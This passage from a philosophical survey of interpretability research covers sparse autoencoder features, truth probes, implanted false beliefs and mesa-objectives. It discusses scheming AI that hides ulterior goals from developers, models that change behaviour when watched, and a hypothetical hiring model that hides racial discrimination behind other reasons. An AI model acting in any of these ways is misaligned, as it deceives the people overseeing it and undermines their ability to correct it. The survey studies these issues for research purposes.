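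The amount of overlap depends partly on the method. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries of the first kind had reported that runs shared over 90% of items. But agreement between runs is not enough to show that the items belong to the model, because a procedure can make the same mistake every time.

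In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied what changes between runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 items, on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each item in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had an item with a similar direction. About 52% of the items were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

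The stable items also had more effect on GPT-2's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed a set of stable items from the reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2, it became much worse at predicting the next word. Removing four times as many unstable items, to compensate for their being active less often, had only a modest effect. Labels for unstable items more often described fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of labels for stable items. On a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable items disappeared, though many labels still scored well. Measuring how often items reappear can therefore reveal a difference that label scores can miss.

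The unstable items differed from one dictionary to another, but together they covered much the same part of the space each time, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions along which the unstable items of one dictionary vary, and found that these directions described the unstable items of another dictionary almost as well as those of the first.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They built activations from 100 known directions in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed anywhere in the space, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the eighty almost every time. Items for the twenty reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the plane itself was recognisable. The researchers acknowledge that this possible cause needn't explain every unstable item in a real model. By their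 measure, the unstable items in GPT-2 spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, so naming their shared subspace is much less specific than naming a direction.

### Bigger dictionaries and "blue squares"

The researcher also has to choose how many items the dictionary will have. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 items. When they inserted items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some of them improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. In the dictionary with 1,536 items, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-item dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure".

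Other items in the larger dictionaries seemed to repackage what the smaller ones already had. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A six-item dictionary might have one item for each colour and one for each shape, so that a blue square activates two. A nine-item dictionary could have one item for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the network's activations for a blue square are their sum. The six-item dictionary reconstructs this sum with two activities of 1, for a total of 2. The nine-item dictionary needs one activity of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty because its total is lower, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

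To see whether real items are combinations of this sort, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 items. It had 2,304 items of its own and used about four of them for each direction. It split an item for Albert Einstein into parts whose labels included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini, a language model, was given the labels of the parts and asked which of five items they came from, it was right 73% of the time.

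This is good evidence that the Einstein item is not a smallest unit, but weaker evidence that its parts are. The parts came from the same kind of training, with the same pressure towards sparsity, and accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether any unique and complete set of smallest units exists, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

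### Items with holes in them

In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an item, number 6510, that seemed to detect words starting with S. It scored 0.81 on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But it did not activate on "short", although a linear probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. The pressure towards sparsity also explains this failure.

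Another item, number 1085, was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as item 6510's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much information about the letter S. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the word's first letter and switched off one item at a time. Switching off item 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other item. After they removed the part of item 1085 that lay along the probe's direction, switching the item off had no significant effect.

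The general item was inactive in a case covered by a more specific one, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. Since every occurrence of "short" starts with S, the autoencoder can include the S direction in the "short" item and leave the "starts with S" item inactive. That reconstructs the activations equally well with one active item instead of two. The same thing happened in artificial data built from four known directions. A four-item autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only in the presence of another, the item for the more general direction was inactive whenever the specific one was present. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training objective in such a case.

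"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. None of the items tested identified first letters as well as the probes did. An item labelled "deception" could be active on most kinds of deceit but inactive on fraudulent e-mails, because the dictionary has a separate item for those. The texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

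### Useful without being unique

People who use dictionaries can accept most of this and reply that changing an item's activity changes what the model writes. The best-known example is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". *Case Study* reports that holding this item at about five times its usual activity makes a model write about the bridge in response to all sorts of prompts. At ten times or more, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. Item 1085 is a more precise example because it affected a particular answer, and the researchers could trace that effect to one component of the item's direction. These directions are real by Hacking's standard, since researchers can use them to change a model's output.

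Such results support some items much better than others. *Case Study* says that researchers have shown predictable effects for strong items like the bridge but haven't tested most of a typical dictionary. They also rarely check what else changes when they amplify an item. And an effect at five times the usual activity doesn't show what the item does at its usual level.

The second part of the defence is that a coordinate system can be useful without being the only one. A surveyor can measure a field from north to south or along its hedges, and either map will show where the well is. Paulo and Belrose similarly call dictionaries a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the space of activations. Williams and colleagues go further and question the hope that there is one correct way to divide a network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) express that hope in *Open Problems in Mechanistic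 Interpretability* when they ask how to carve a network "at its joints". Biologists, by comparison, study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and choose according to what they want to explain.

Both comparisons slightly overstate how closely different dictionaries are related. The surveyor's two maps contain the same information, whereas two dictionaries can each leave out something that the other includes. Organs consist of cells, and cells of molecules, so a biologist can say how the levels fit together. Some items in larger dictionaries fit inside items in smaller ones in the same way, as when an item for words starting with L splits into one for capitals and one for lower case. Two dictionaries of the same size from different seeds aren't related like that, although the shared subspaces partly connect them.

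The defence does give some claims a definite referent. "Item 6510 in this dictionary is inactive on 'short'" refers to a particular list of learned numbers, and anyone with the files can check it. The defence works less well for claims about "the model's features". "The model has 16,384 features at this layer" would be an odd claim, because a researcher chose that number. "The model's deception feature" has the same problem, though less obviously, because it assumes that exactly one such feature exists and that it would reappear if somebody retrained the dictionary with another seed or size. Part of that assumption may be justified for a stable item with a known effect, but a researcher would have to show this for each item.

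Even then, the label could be wrong. Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. A feature that is active on stories about swindlers may represent deception as a topic, just as another represents the Golden Gate Bridge, without the model deceiving anyone. If amplifying the feature produced more false statements, that wouldn't prove deception either, because a model also produces false statements when it writes fiction or plays a role. Whether the model is lying depends on what it believes and intends, and neither the texts that activate the feature most nor its effect on the output is enough to establish that.

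## Belief: directions that separate true from false statements

To find out what a model believes, researchers have mostly looked for a direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones. They can check such a direction more easily than a sparse autoencoder's label for "deception", because they know which of their test statements are true. But many other properties of a statement tend to correlate with its truth, and the direction may represent one of those instead. Even a direction that perfectly separates true statements from false ones might have no effect on what the model does.

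### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Probe the model on settled facts, such as which country a city is in |
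| Coherence | The state respects logic and doesn't depend on wording | Compare a statement with its negation, with paraphrases, and with longer statements that contain it |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for every subject | Train a probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about plants |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as people rely on beliefs, to produce its output | Change the state and see whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way |

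To count as used, an internal state must affect more than whether the model says "true" or "false". In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined tests, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should recommend the newspaper.

These conditions can serve as the theory T in the Ramsey-Lewis method. They differ from the toy theory of belief, which required the state to change with evidence but did not require it to be accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein considered testing whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training, but decided this would be too hard. Nobody knows which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet. Accuracy is easier to test, but only on questions with settled answers. That excludes much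 of economics and philosophy, where people might especially want to know what a model believes.

Whether a model meets the uniformity condition depends partly on researchers' methods, so a model could come to meet it without changing, as methods improve. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth piecemeal, with a different direction for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. They add that better methods might find a pattern in what now looks piecemeal.

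### Why "not" caused trouble

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked for beliefs using accuracy alone. They recorded a model's activations on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and trained a classifier to separate the true ones from the false ones. The classifier did well, but Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, while guessing would give 50%. Training the classifier on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

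A year earlier, Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find beliefs through coherence, without telling the probe which statements were true. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The probe assigned each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training made this quantity as small as possible:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

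The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, which the second term penalises. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations of each version, since otherwise the probe could have just detected the word "yes".

Many properties other than truth also make this quantity zero. Suppose p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for every question that mentions a city, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms are then zero, even though the probe detects mentions of cities rather than truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that any yes-or-no property of the questions can make the quantity zero in this way. They also inserted a character's opinion into the prompts and found that the method could pick out the opinion instead of the right answer. Levinstein and Herrmann had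 found that this method, too, was unreliable when they rephrased sentences with negations.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also tested use. They found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on false statements from its average activations on true ones. They then asked the model whether various statements were true, shifted its activations along the direction, and checked how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. The shifts could make the model treat a true statement as false, or vice versa. This is much better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, although the test is less demanding than the umbrella test. But Marks and Tegmark also found that statements about cities and their negations seemed to have different truth directions, which counts against uniformity.

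A later proposal by Lennart Bürger and colleagues may explain both the differing directions and the earlier failures. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Bürger and colleagues concluded that models have a two-dimensional truth subspace. One direction, g, separates true from false in the same way for all sentences. The other, p, reverses when a sentence contains a negation. In a simplified version, where both are equally strong, four sentences would have these positions:

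| Sentence | g | p | g + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins can swim (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Penguins can fly (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Penguins cannot swim (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Training a classifier only on sentences without "not" doesn't favor g over p, so the classifier may well use their sum. The sum perfectly separates the two sentences without "not" but is zero for both sentences with "not", so the classifier does no better than chance on those. If p were stronger than g, it would do worse than chance on them.

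In the table, p, the value along the second direction, is positive whenever the sentence would be true without the "not". A model might judge "penguins can fly" first and then apply the negation, leaving both results in its activations. This could explain the second direction. It is only a guess, but Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers when sentences had a more complicated logical structure. If the guess is right, g is the better candidate for the model's belief about the whole sentence, and p gives its belief about the sentence without the "not".

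### True, widely believed, or what the speaker would say

Some properties behave just like truth when we add "not" to a statement. Suppose a model is reading text by a biologist who knows a lot about plants and animals but thinks the Moon landings were faked. A researcher trains a probe on the first three statements below and later adds the other three.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Would the biologist say it? |
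|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Seven is larger than two | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguins can fly | no | no | no |
| *Added:* The colour red makes bulls angry | no | yes | no |
| *Added:* In botany, a banana is a berry | yes | no | yes |
| *Added:* People have walked on the Moon | yes | yes | no |

On the first three statements, a probe that follows popular opinion or the biologist's views is as accurate as one that follows truth. Adding negations wouldn't distinguish these probes, since both most people and the biologist would deny that Paris is not in France. All three probes would also score perfectly on the objective that Burns and colleagues used. On the added statements, a probe for popular opinion is wrong about bulls and bananas, and a probe for the biologist's views is wrong about the Moon.

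This test works only if the model has learned the facts about bulls. If it has learned the popular misconception instead, a perfect probe for its beliefs should classify the statement about bulls as true, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the probe tracks popular opinion. The researcher needs other evidence that the model has learned the facts, such as its answers to related questions. The statements that models most reliably get right also tend to be ones that most people get right, which makes them the least useful for separating truth from popularity.

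There are also more alternatives to "true" than anyone can list. For example, "true and easy to check online" fits all six statements equally well, and the researcher would need more statements to rule it out.

### Beliefs that researchers implant

Researchers can separate a model's beliefs from the truth by training it to believe something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, a language model wrote tens of thousands of documents that treated it as fact, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with stating the claim in the prompt and with editing the model's weights directly.

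After training on the documents, the model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimates of bakeries' equipment budgets. It usually stood by the claim when the researchers told it that its training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. Models that had only read a claim in the prompt also used it in tasks, but often gave it up when challenged. Direct editing rarely made a model use a claim consistently.

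Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on 200 unrelated true and false answers and applied them to the implanted claims. The probes classified most of the claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. They did the same for claims given in the prompt, which the models often abandoned. A "true" classification therefore doesn't distinguish a claim the model will keep asserting from one it asserts only temporarily.

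In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could identify the false claims. They trained a smaller Llama model on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects on which they had not specially trained it. They then trained linear probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five claims about earlier events.

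Slocum and colleagues warn that the probes can pick out a claim without the model disbelieving it. The documents about false claims contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one of the probes seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was. So even planting a false claim doesn't give researchers a known answer the way an Othello board does. They know what they trained the model on, but not whether it came to believe the claim.

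One result shows how "belief" can lack a definite application. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. We could say that the model believes the law in one context and not in another, or that it has no settled belief about gravity. The four conditions don't settle which description is right, because none of them specifies how many contexts a belief has to cover.

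Herrmann and Levinstein also left open how stable a belief has to be over time. They see little reason to require stability while training is changing a model's weights, but suggest that some beliefs should last through a conversation. The arguments in Slocum and colleagues' debates test this second kind of stability. But a good argument is evidence, and anyone who responds to evidence should sometimes change their mind, so the model that best resists arguments doesn't necessarily have the most genuine beliefs.

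*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the flexibility of a prompt with the strength of training. Researchers trained a model on documents, each paired with a prompt stating the false fact that the document assumed, so that the model would learn to treat such facts as true whenever they appeared in its prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting beliefs did not withstand repeated push-back. They were also less robust than those of 25 comparison models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

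### Beliefs that lie along a curve

People also believe things to different degrees, and these degrees may not correspond to positions along a straight line. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the bell curve, so it had in effect estimated the curve's average and spread. The model's activations for bell curves with averages from 300 to 700 lay along a bent path.

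Because the path is bent, moving activations in a straight line can change a belief that was meant to stay the same. A straight line between two points on a circle passes inside the circle, and a straight line between two points on the bent path similarly leaves the path. Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from those for an average of 300 towards those for 700, meaning to change only the model's belief about the average. When the model's predictions reached an average of 500, they were also spread much too widely, so the intervention had changed its belief about the spread too. Following the bent path changed the average and kept the spread about the same.

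A set of linear probes could still tell nine averages apart with 99% accuracy at the last layer, so high accuracy didn't show that the path was bent. The bend became apparent when a probe trained to separate two neighbouring averages did worse on pairs further away.

The experiment also tracked how beliefs change. After 1,000 numbers with an average of 300, the average jumped to 700. The model's predicted average soon caught up, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 further tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to narrow again. A person who saw the same change might also reasonably become less certain for a while.

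It is less clear whether these estimates are beliefs in the sense that matters to people worried about lying. The model only has to predict the next number, so its estimate of the bell curve is hard to separate from its output. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that separates the two somewhat better. Networks learned to predict data from a process with hidden states, and their activations represented the probability of each state. The activations also carried information about the future that the networks didn't need for the next prediction. Sarfati and colleagues say their results are limited to numbers, so a belief that Paris is in France might have a quite different shape.

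### What a character believes

A story can establish what a character believes, even when nobody knows what the model believes. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and neither sees what the other does. If Bob pours coffee into a cup and Carla fills another container, the model should answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes is in the cup, and "unknown" when asked what he believes is in Carla's container.

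Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. To answer a question, it first finds the right drink's label, such as "second drink", and then uses the label to retrieve the word "coffee". They tested this with interchange interventions on Llama 3 70B. In one pair of stories, one story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the answer was "coffee". In the other, the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned.

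The researchers copied activations from the end of the question in the tea story into the coffee story. If the activations contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If they contained only the label "first drink", it should output "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. The model output "beer" when the copied activations came from layers 34 to 52, a result few rival explanations would have predicted, and "tea" when they came from after layer 56.

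*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how models distinguish a character's belief from reality. The models read texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The researchers found a small subspace, which they call a slot, that held the colour. They had trained it to control answers about Anna's belief, but it controlled answers about reality almost as well. The slot therefore did not determine whether the colour was Anna's belief or a fact.

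The choice depended on another subspace, at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router. By default, the models completed "The cup is" with "red". The researchers then copied in the router's activations from a text in which somebody believed that a different object had a different colour. The answer changed to "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never to the colour from the other text. In one model, removing the router during an ordinary run reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

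A linear probe on the colour words also identified, with 100% accuracy, whether a colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. But the slot's effect on the answer didn't depend on that information, so anyone relying on the probe would probably have looked for the distinction in the wrong place.

These experiments give "the model's representation of Anna's belief" a fairly definite referent, but they don't give one to "the model's belief". The cup is imaginary, and "reality" in the story is just what the text asserts. A model could read a story which states that Paris is really in Italy, answer questions about the story as if that were true, and still use the correct location when planning somebody's holiday. Steele and colleagues treat reality as one perspective that the model can select, and take no position on whether the states they found meet Herrmann and Levinstein's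 conditions.

This suggests another interpretation of truth directions, that they may represent what the current text treats as true. It fits the finding that standard probes classified false claims as true when the claims merely appeared in the prompt. To distinguish this property from the model's own belief, researchers would need to probe the same statement inside and outside texts that assert its opposite.

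### A log of everything a model believes

The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to go well beyond individual probes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough. A model with active concepts of killing and humans might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents that a war has broken out, we also need to know whether it believes this or has it as a goal. Philosophers call states like belief and desire propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to something that could be true or false.

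Chalmers proposes working towards "thought logging", in which a system would list a model's attitudes as it runs. During a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes endlessly many things that follow from it, such as that it is raining or snowing. The log would therefore have to include only the attitudes that are active or important.

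No current method comes close to listing a model's beliefs and goals. Researchers have edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked for a tower in Rome. Probes need examples with known answers for each statement, so they can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals, since researchers have no set of goals that they know a model has. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that researchers didn't choose in advance, but they don't show how those concepts combine into claims.

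One experiment that Chalmers finds suggestive used separate probes for names and countries, and another probe to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes could decode "Greg lives in Italy" without a probe for that sentence. The method worked only for the kinds of things the researchers had chosen in advance.

There is also no agreed theory of which physical or computational facts make a state a belief with a particular content. Chalmers divides most existing theories into those based on information (what a state correlates with) and those based on use (what it brings about). Probes provide evidence about information, and interventions provide evidence about use. Information-based theories do not easily account for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use-based theories often leave several contents possible. Many philosophers now combine the two, as Herrmann and Levinstein's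 conditions do.

Chalmers says researchers can define broader attitudes that don't require a mind, in reply to the objection that a model can't have beliefs because it lacks one. In this broader sense, even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. He also thinks several notions are close to belief, and that arguments about which one is really belief are partly verbal.

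A definition of "belief" loose enough to include thermostats avoids a long dispute, but it doesn't settle what the word refers to in a language model, because it will probably fit many states in a large network. Researchers who want to use the word to help predict whether a model will stand by an answer will need a narrower definition, and will have to say which one they are using.

### Belief or acceptance

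Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't show whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial but privately have serious doubts. This acceptance guides what the lawyer does in court, has to be reasonably consistent, and can cover many subjects, so it could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's definition of belief.

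Philosophers usually distinguish belief from acceptance by comparing different situations. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while what people accept can depend on the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede think that a probe trained on "true" and "false" labels is too crude to detect this difference. They raise a similar worry about detecting whether a model has different beliefs in different contexts, as some philosophers think people do.

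They recommend studying behaviour first, across a wide range of conversations. Researchers would vary the prompt, the model's training and instructions, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. One of their precedents is research on fish that use electric fields to find objects in the dark. Scientists had applied electrical signals to the whole fish, but by watching the fish hunt they learned that signals from prey affect only a small area of the fish. When they applied similarly localized signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

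The objection is strong against anyone who trains one probe on one set of statements and claims that it detects beliefs. For example, standard probes classified the claims that Slocum and colleagues put in the prompt as true. Models acted on these claims but often dropped them when challenged. That looks more like acceptance than belief, and the models' behaviour revealed the difference, rather than the probes.

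Behaviour may not be enough to show what a model believes without evidence from inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. They also thought that models did too little for their behaviour to be very informative. That is less true of the systems Friedman and Duede discuss, which can run code and send e-mails, but more behaviour doesn't remove the problem, because developers train models to give answers that people like. A model that believes a claim and a model that has only learned to act as if it does might behave alike in every situation that researchers think of testing. Friedman and Duede themselves mention that a model may change its behaviour when it detects that someone is watching.

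Internal evidence can help in such cases, which is why many researchers first became interested in belief probes as a way to detect deception. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job applicants, rejects some because of their race, and offers other reasons. If its internal states show that race determined the decision, its plausible explanations are weak evidence against this. The fish example also supports looking inside, since the scientists learned which signals to use by observing behaviour, but used those signals to discover a mechanism.

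Researchers could apply Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance to a probe's readings as well as to a model's answers. They could ask a model whether a bridge can carry ten tonnes, first in casual conversation and then when it has to decide whether to send a lorry across. If only the stakes rise and the evidence stays the same, a reading that measures belief should stay about the same, even if the model becomes more cautious about the lorry. New evidence about the bridge should change both the reading and the model's caution. If the reading changed with the stakes alone, the probe would more likely be measuring what the model accepts, or perhaps just detecting that the conversation had become serious. Researchers could test for this second possibility by raising the stakes in conversations about something else and checking whether the reading for the bridge still changed.

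## Goal: what a trained system is after

To predict what a model will do from what it believes, researchers also need to know its goals. A driver who believes a bridge can't carry a lorry will turn back, but a saboteur with the same belief might drive on. Researchers can't determine a model's goals from its training setup alone. Developers choose what training rewards, but training only selects networks that score well, and a network might score well while pursuing something else or without pursuing anything.

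### "Mesa-objective"

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined "mesa-objective" for a goal that training might produce inside a network. Their main example of a network that plans, TreeQN, plans because its designers built it to. Hubinger and colleagues could only suggest that another network might learn to plan.

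"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that also searches, the network is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) Suppose the network in a delivery robot generates five routes, estimates how long each would take, and picks the quickest. Its mesa-objective is a short estimated time, even if its developers rewarded it for undamaged parcels.

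Behaviour alone can't show that a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "behavioral objective", for whatever a system appears to optimise. Arguably every system has a behavioral objective, because even a bottle cap achieves the objective of doing exactly what it does, but a network may have no mesa-objective.

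This definition gives "mesa-objective" an unusually definite meaning for a term coined before anyone had found an example. Written as a theory for the Ramsey-Lewis method, it becomes the claim that some quantity in the network has a value for each of several candidate plans, and that the network acts on the plan with the highest value. A researcher could look for such a quantity, change it, and see whether the network chooses differently. If no quantity fits this description, the term doesn't refer to anything in that network.

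Some later work uses the word "goal" without requiring that the system search internally. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that act capably in a new environment but appear to optimise the wrong thing. They rely on the behavioural objective, and say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. They add that goal misgeneralisation and mesa-optimisation might become equivalent if the latter were defined broadly enough. Their new term avoids the unannounced change of meaning that MacCorquodale and Meehl complained about. But people who hear only that an AI system "learned the wrong goal" can easily think that somebody has found a mesa-objective.

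### Whether a network contains a separate goal

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) question whether there is a distinct goal to look for. They were answering an argument in Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, where an AI system hides ulterior goals from its developers. According to that argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, whereas a model that behaves well for the intended reasons needs a fairly specific goal. Since there are "more" possible schemers, we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal.

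Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks memorise their training examples and fail on everything else. Of the functions that fit the training examples, vastly more fail on other inputs than generalise, yet trained networks usually generalise.

One could still defend the counting argument by treating goals as more basic than behaviour, so that training in effect picks a goal and behaviour follows from it. Belrose and Pope call this view "goal realism". It suggests that a network has a "goal slot", whose contents could change while the machinery for achieving goals stayed the same. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns many habits, triggered by different situations, and that people may then summarise these habits as the pursuit of a goal.

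They argue that a goal slot would be inefficient. To be able to pursue any goal that might fill the slot, a network would have to keep information its actual task doesn't need, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that task. Training usually favours specialised networks.

Belrose and Pope also argue that we might not learn much about a system's behaviour from its explicit inner objective. A hospital's planning system might generate many plans with a language model, use a classifier to estimate how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest estimate. This system searches and has an explicit objective, but its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model generates. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never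 operate. Belrose and Pope think it wouldn't pick plans to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training would give such plans extreme scores.

This system is more accurately described as successfully minimising the classifier's score than as trying and failing to avoid lawsuits. It does have an inner objective, but "avoid lawsuits" is the wrong label for it, much as a label can misdescribe a sparse autoencoder's item. However, the example counts against assuming that an inner objective produces coherent behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues made that assumption, but noted that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent behaviour.

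Belrose later described the attack on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative", meant for people who still accepted some version of the counting argument. Critics replied that a system's goals can be a concern even if it has no goal slot, because a system made of habits could still steer towards the same outcome in many situations. Belrose and Pope accept that people can usefully describe some systems as pursuing goals. The remaining disagreement is largely about how far such goal-directed behaviour extends. *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, for example, doubts that larger language models will acquire a goal that stays roughly the same across situations, which would mean a model thinking about making paperclips even while helping with maths homework.

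### The coin at the end of the level

Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. If most small black dots around it are flies, a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Belrose and Pope answer that the frog has no precise inner target. In their view, a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is "aimed at the right things" in every sense that matters in practice.

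That answer is less reassuring when the situation changes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

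An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the agent was after the coin and moderately good at getting it.

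"Go right" and "go to the wall" also predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which favours "go right". Other goals remain possible, such as "get away from the start", which a level that began at the right-hand end would help to test.

The training method used an actor, which chooses the agent's moves, and a critic, whose estimate of how much reward to expect is a second candidate for the agent's goal. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor carried on past that point. Because the critic helps to train the actor but doesn't choose its moves, its estimate isn't a mesa-objective in the original sense. A researcher looking inside the system for its goal might well choose the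 critic anyway, because it assigns a value to each situation.

The experiment does not show that the actor has a goal. A network that moves right unless something is in the way would behave the same way without comparing any plans.

More varied training can change the result. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere.

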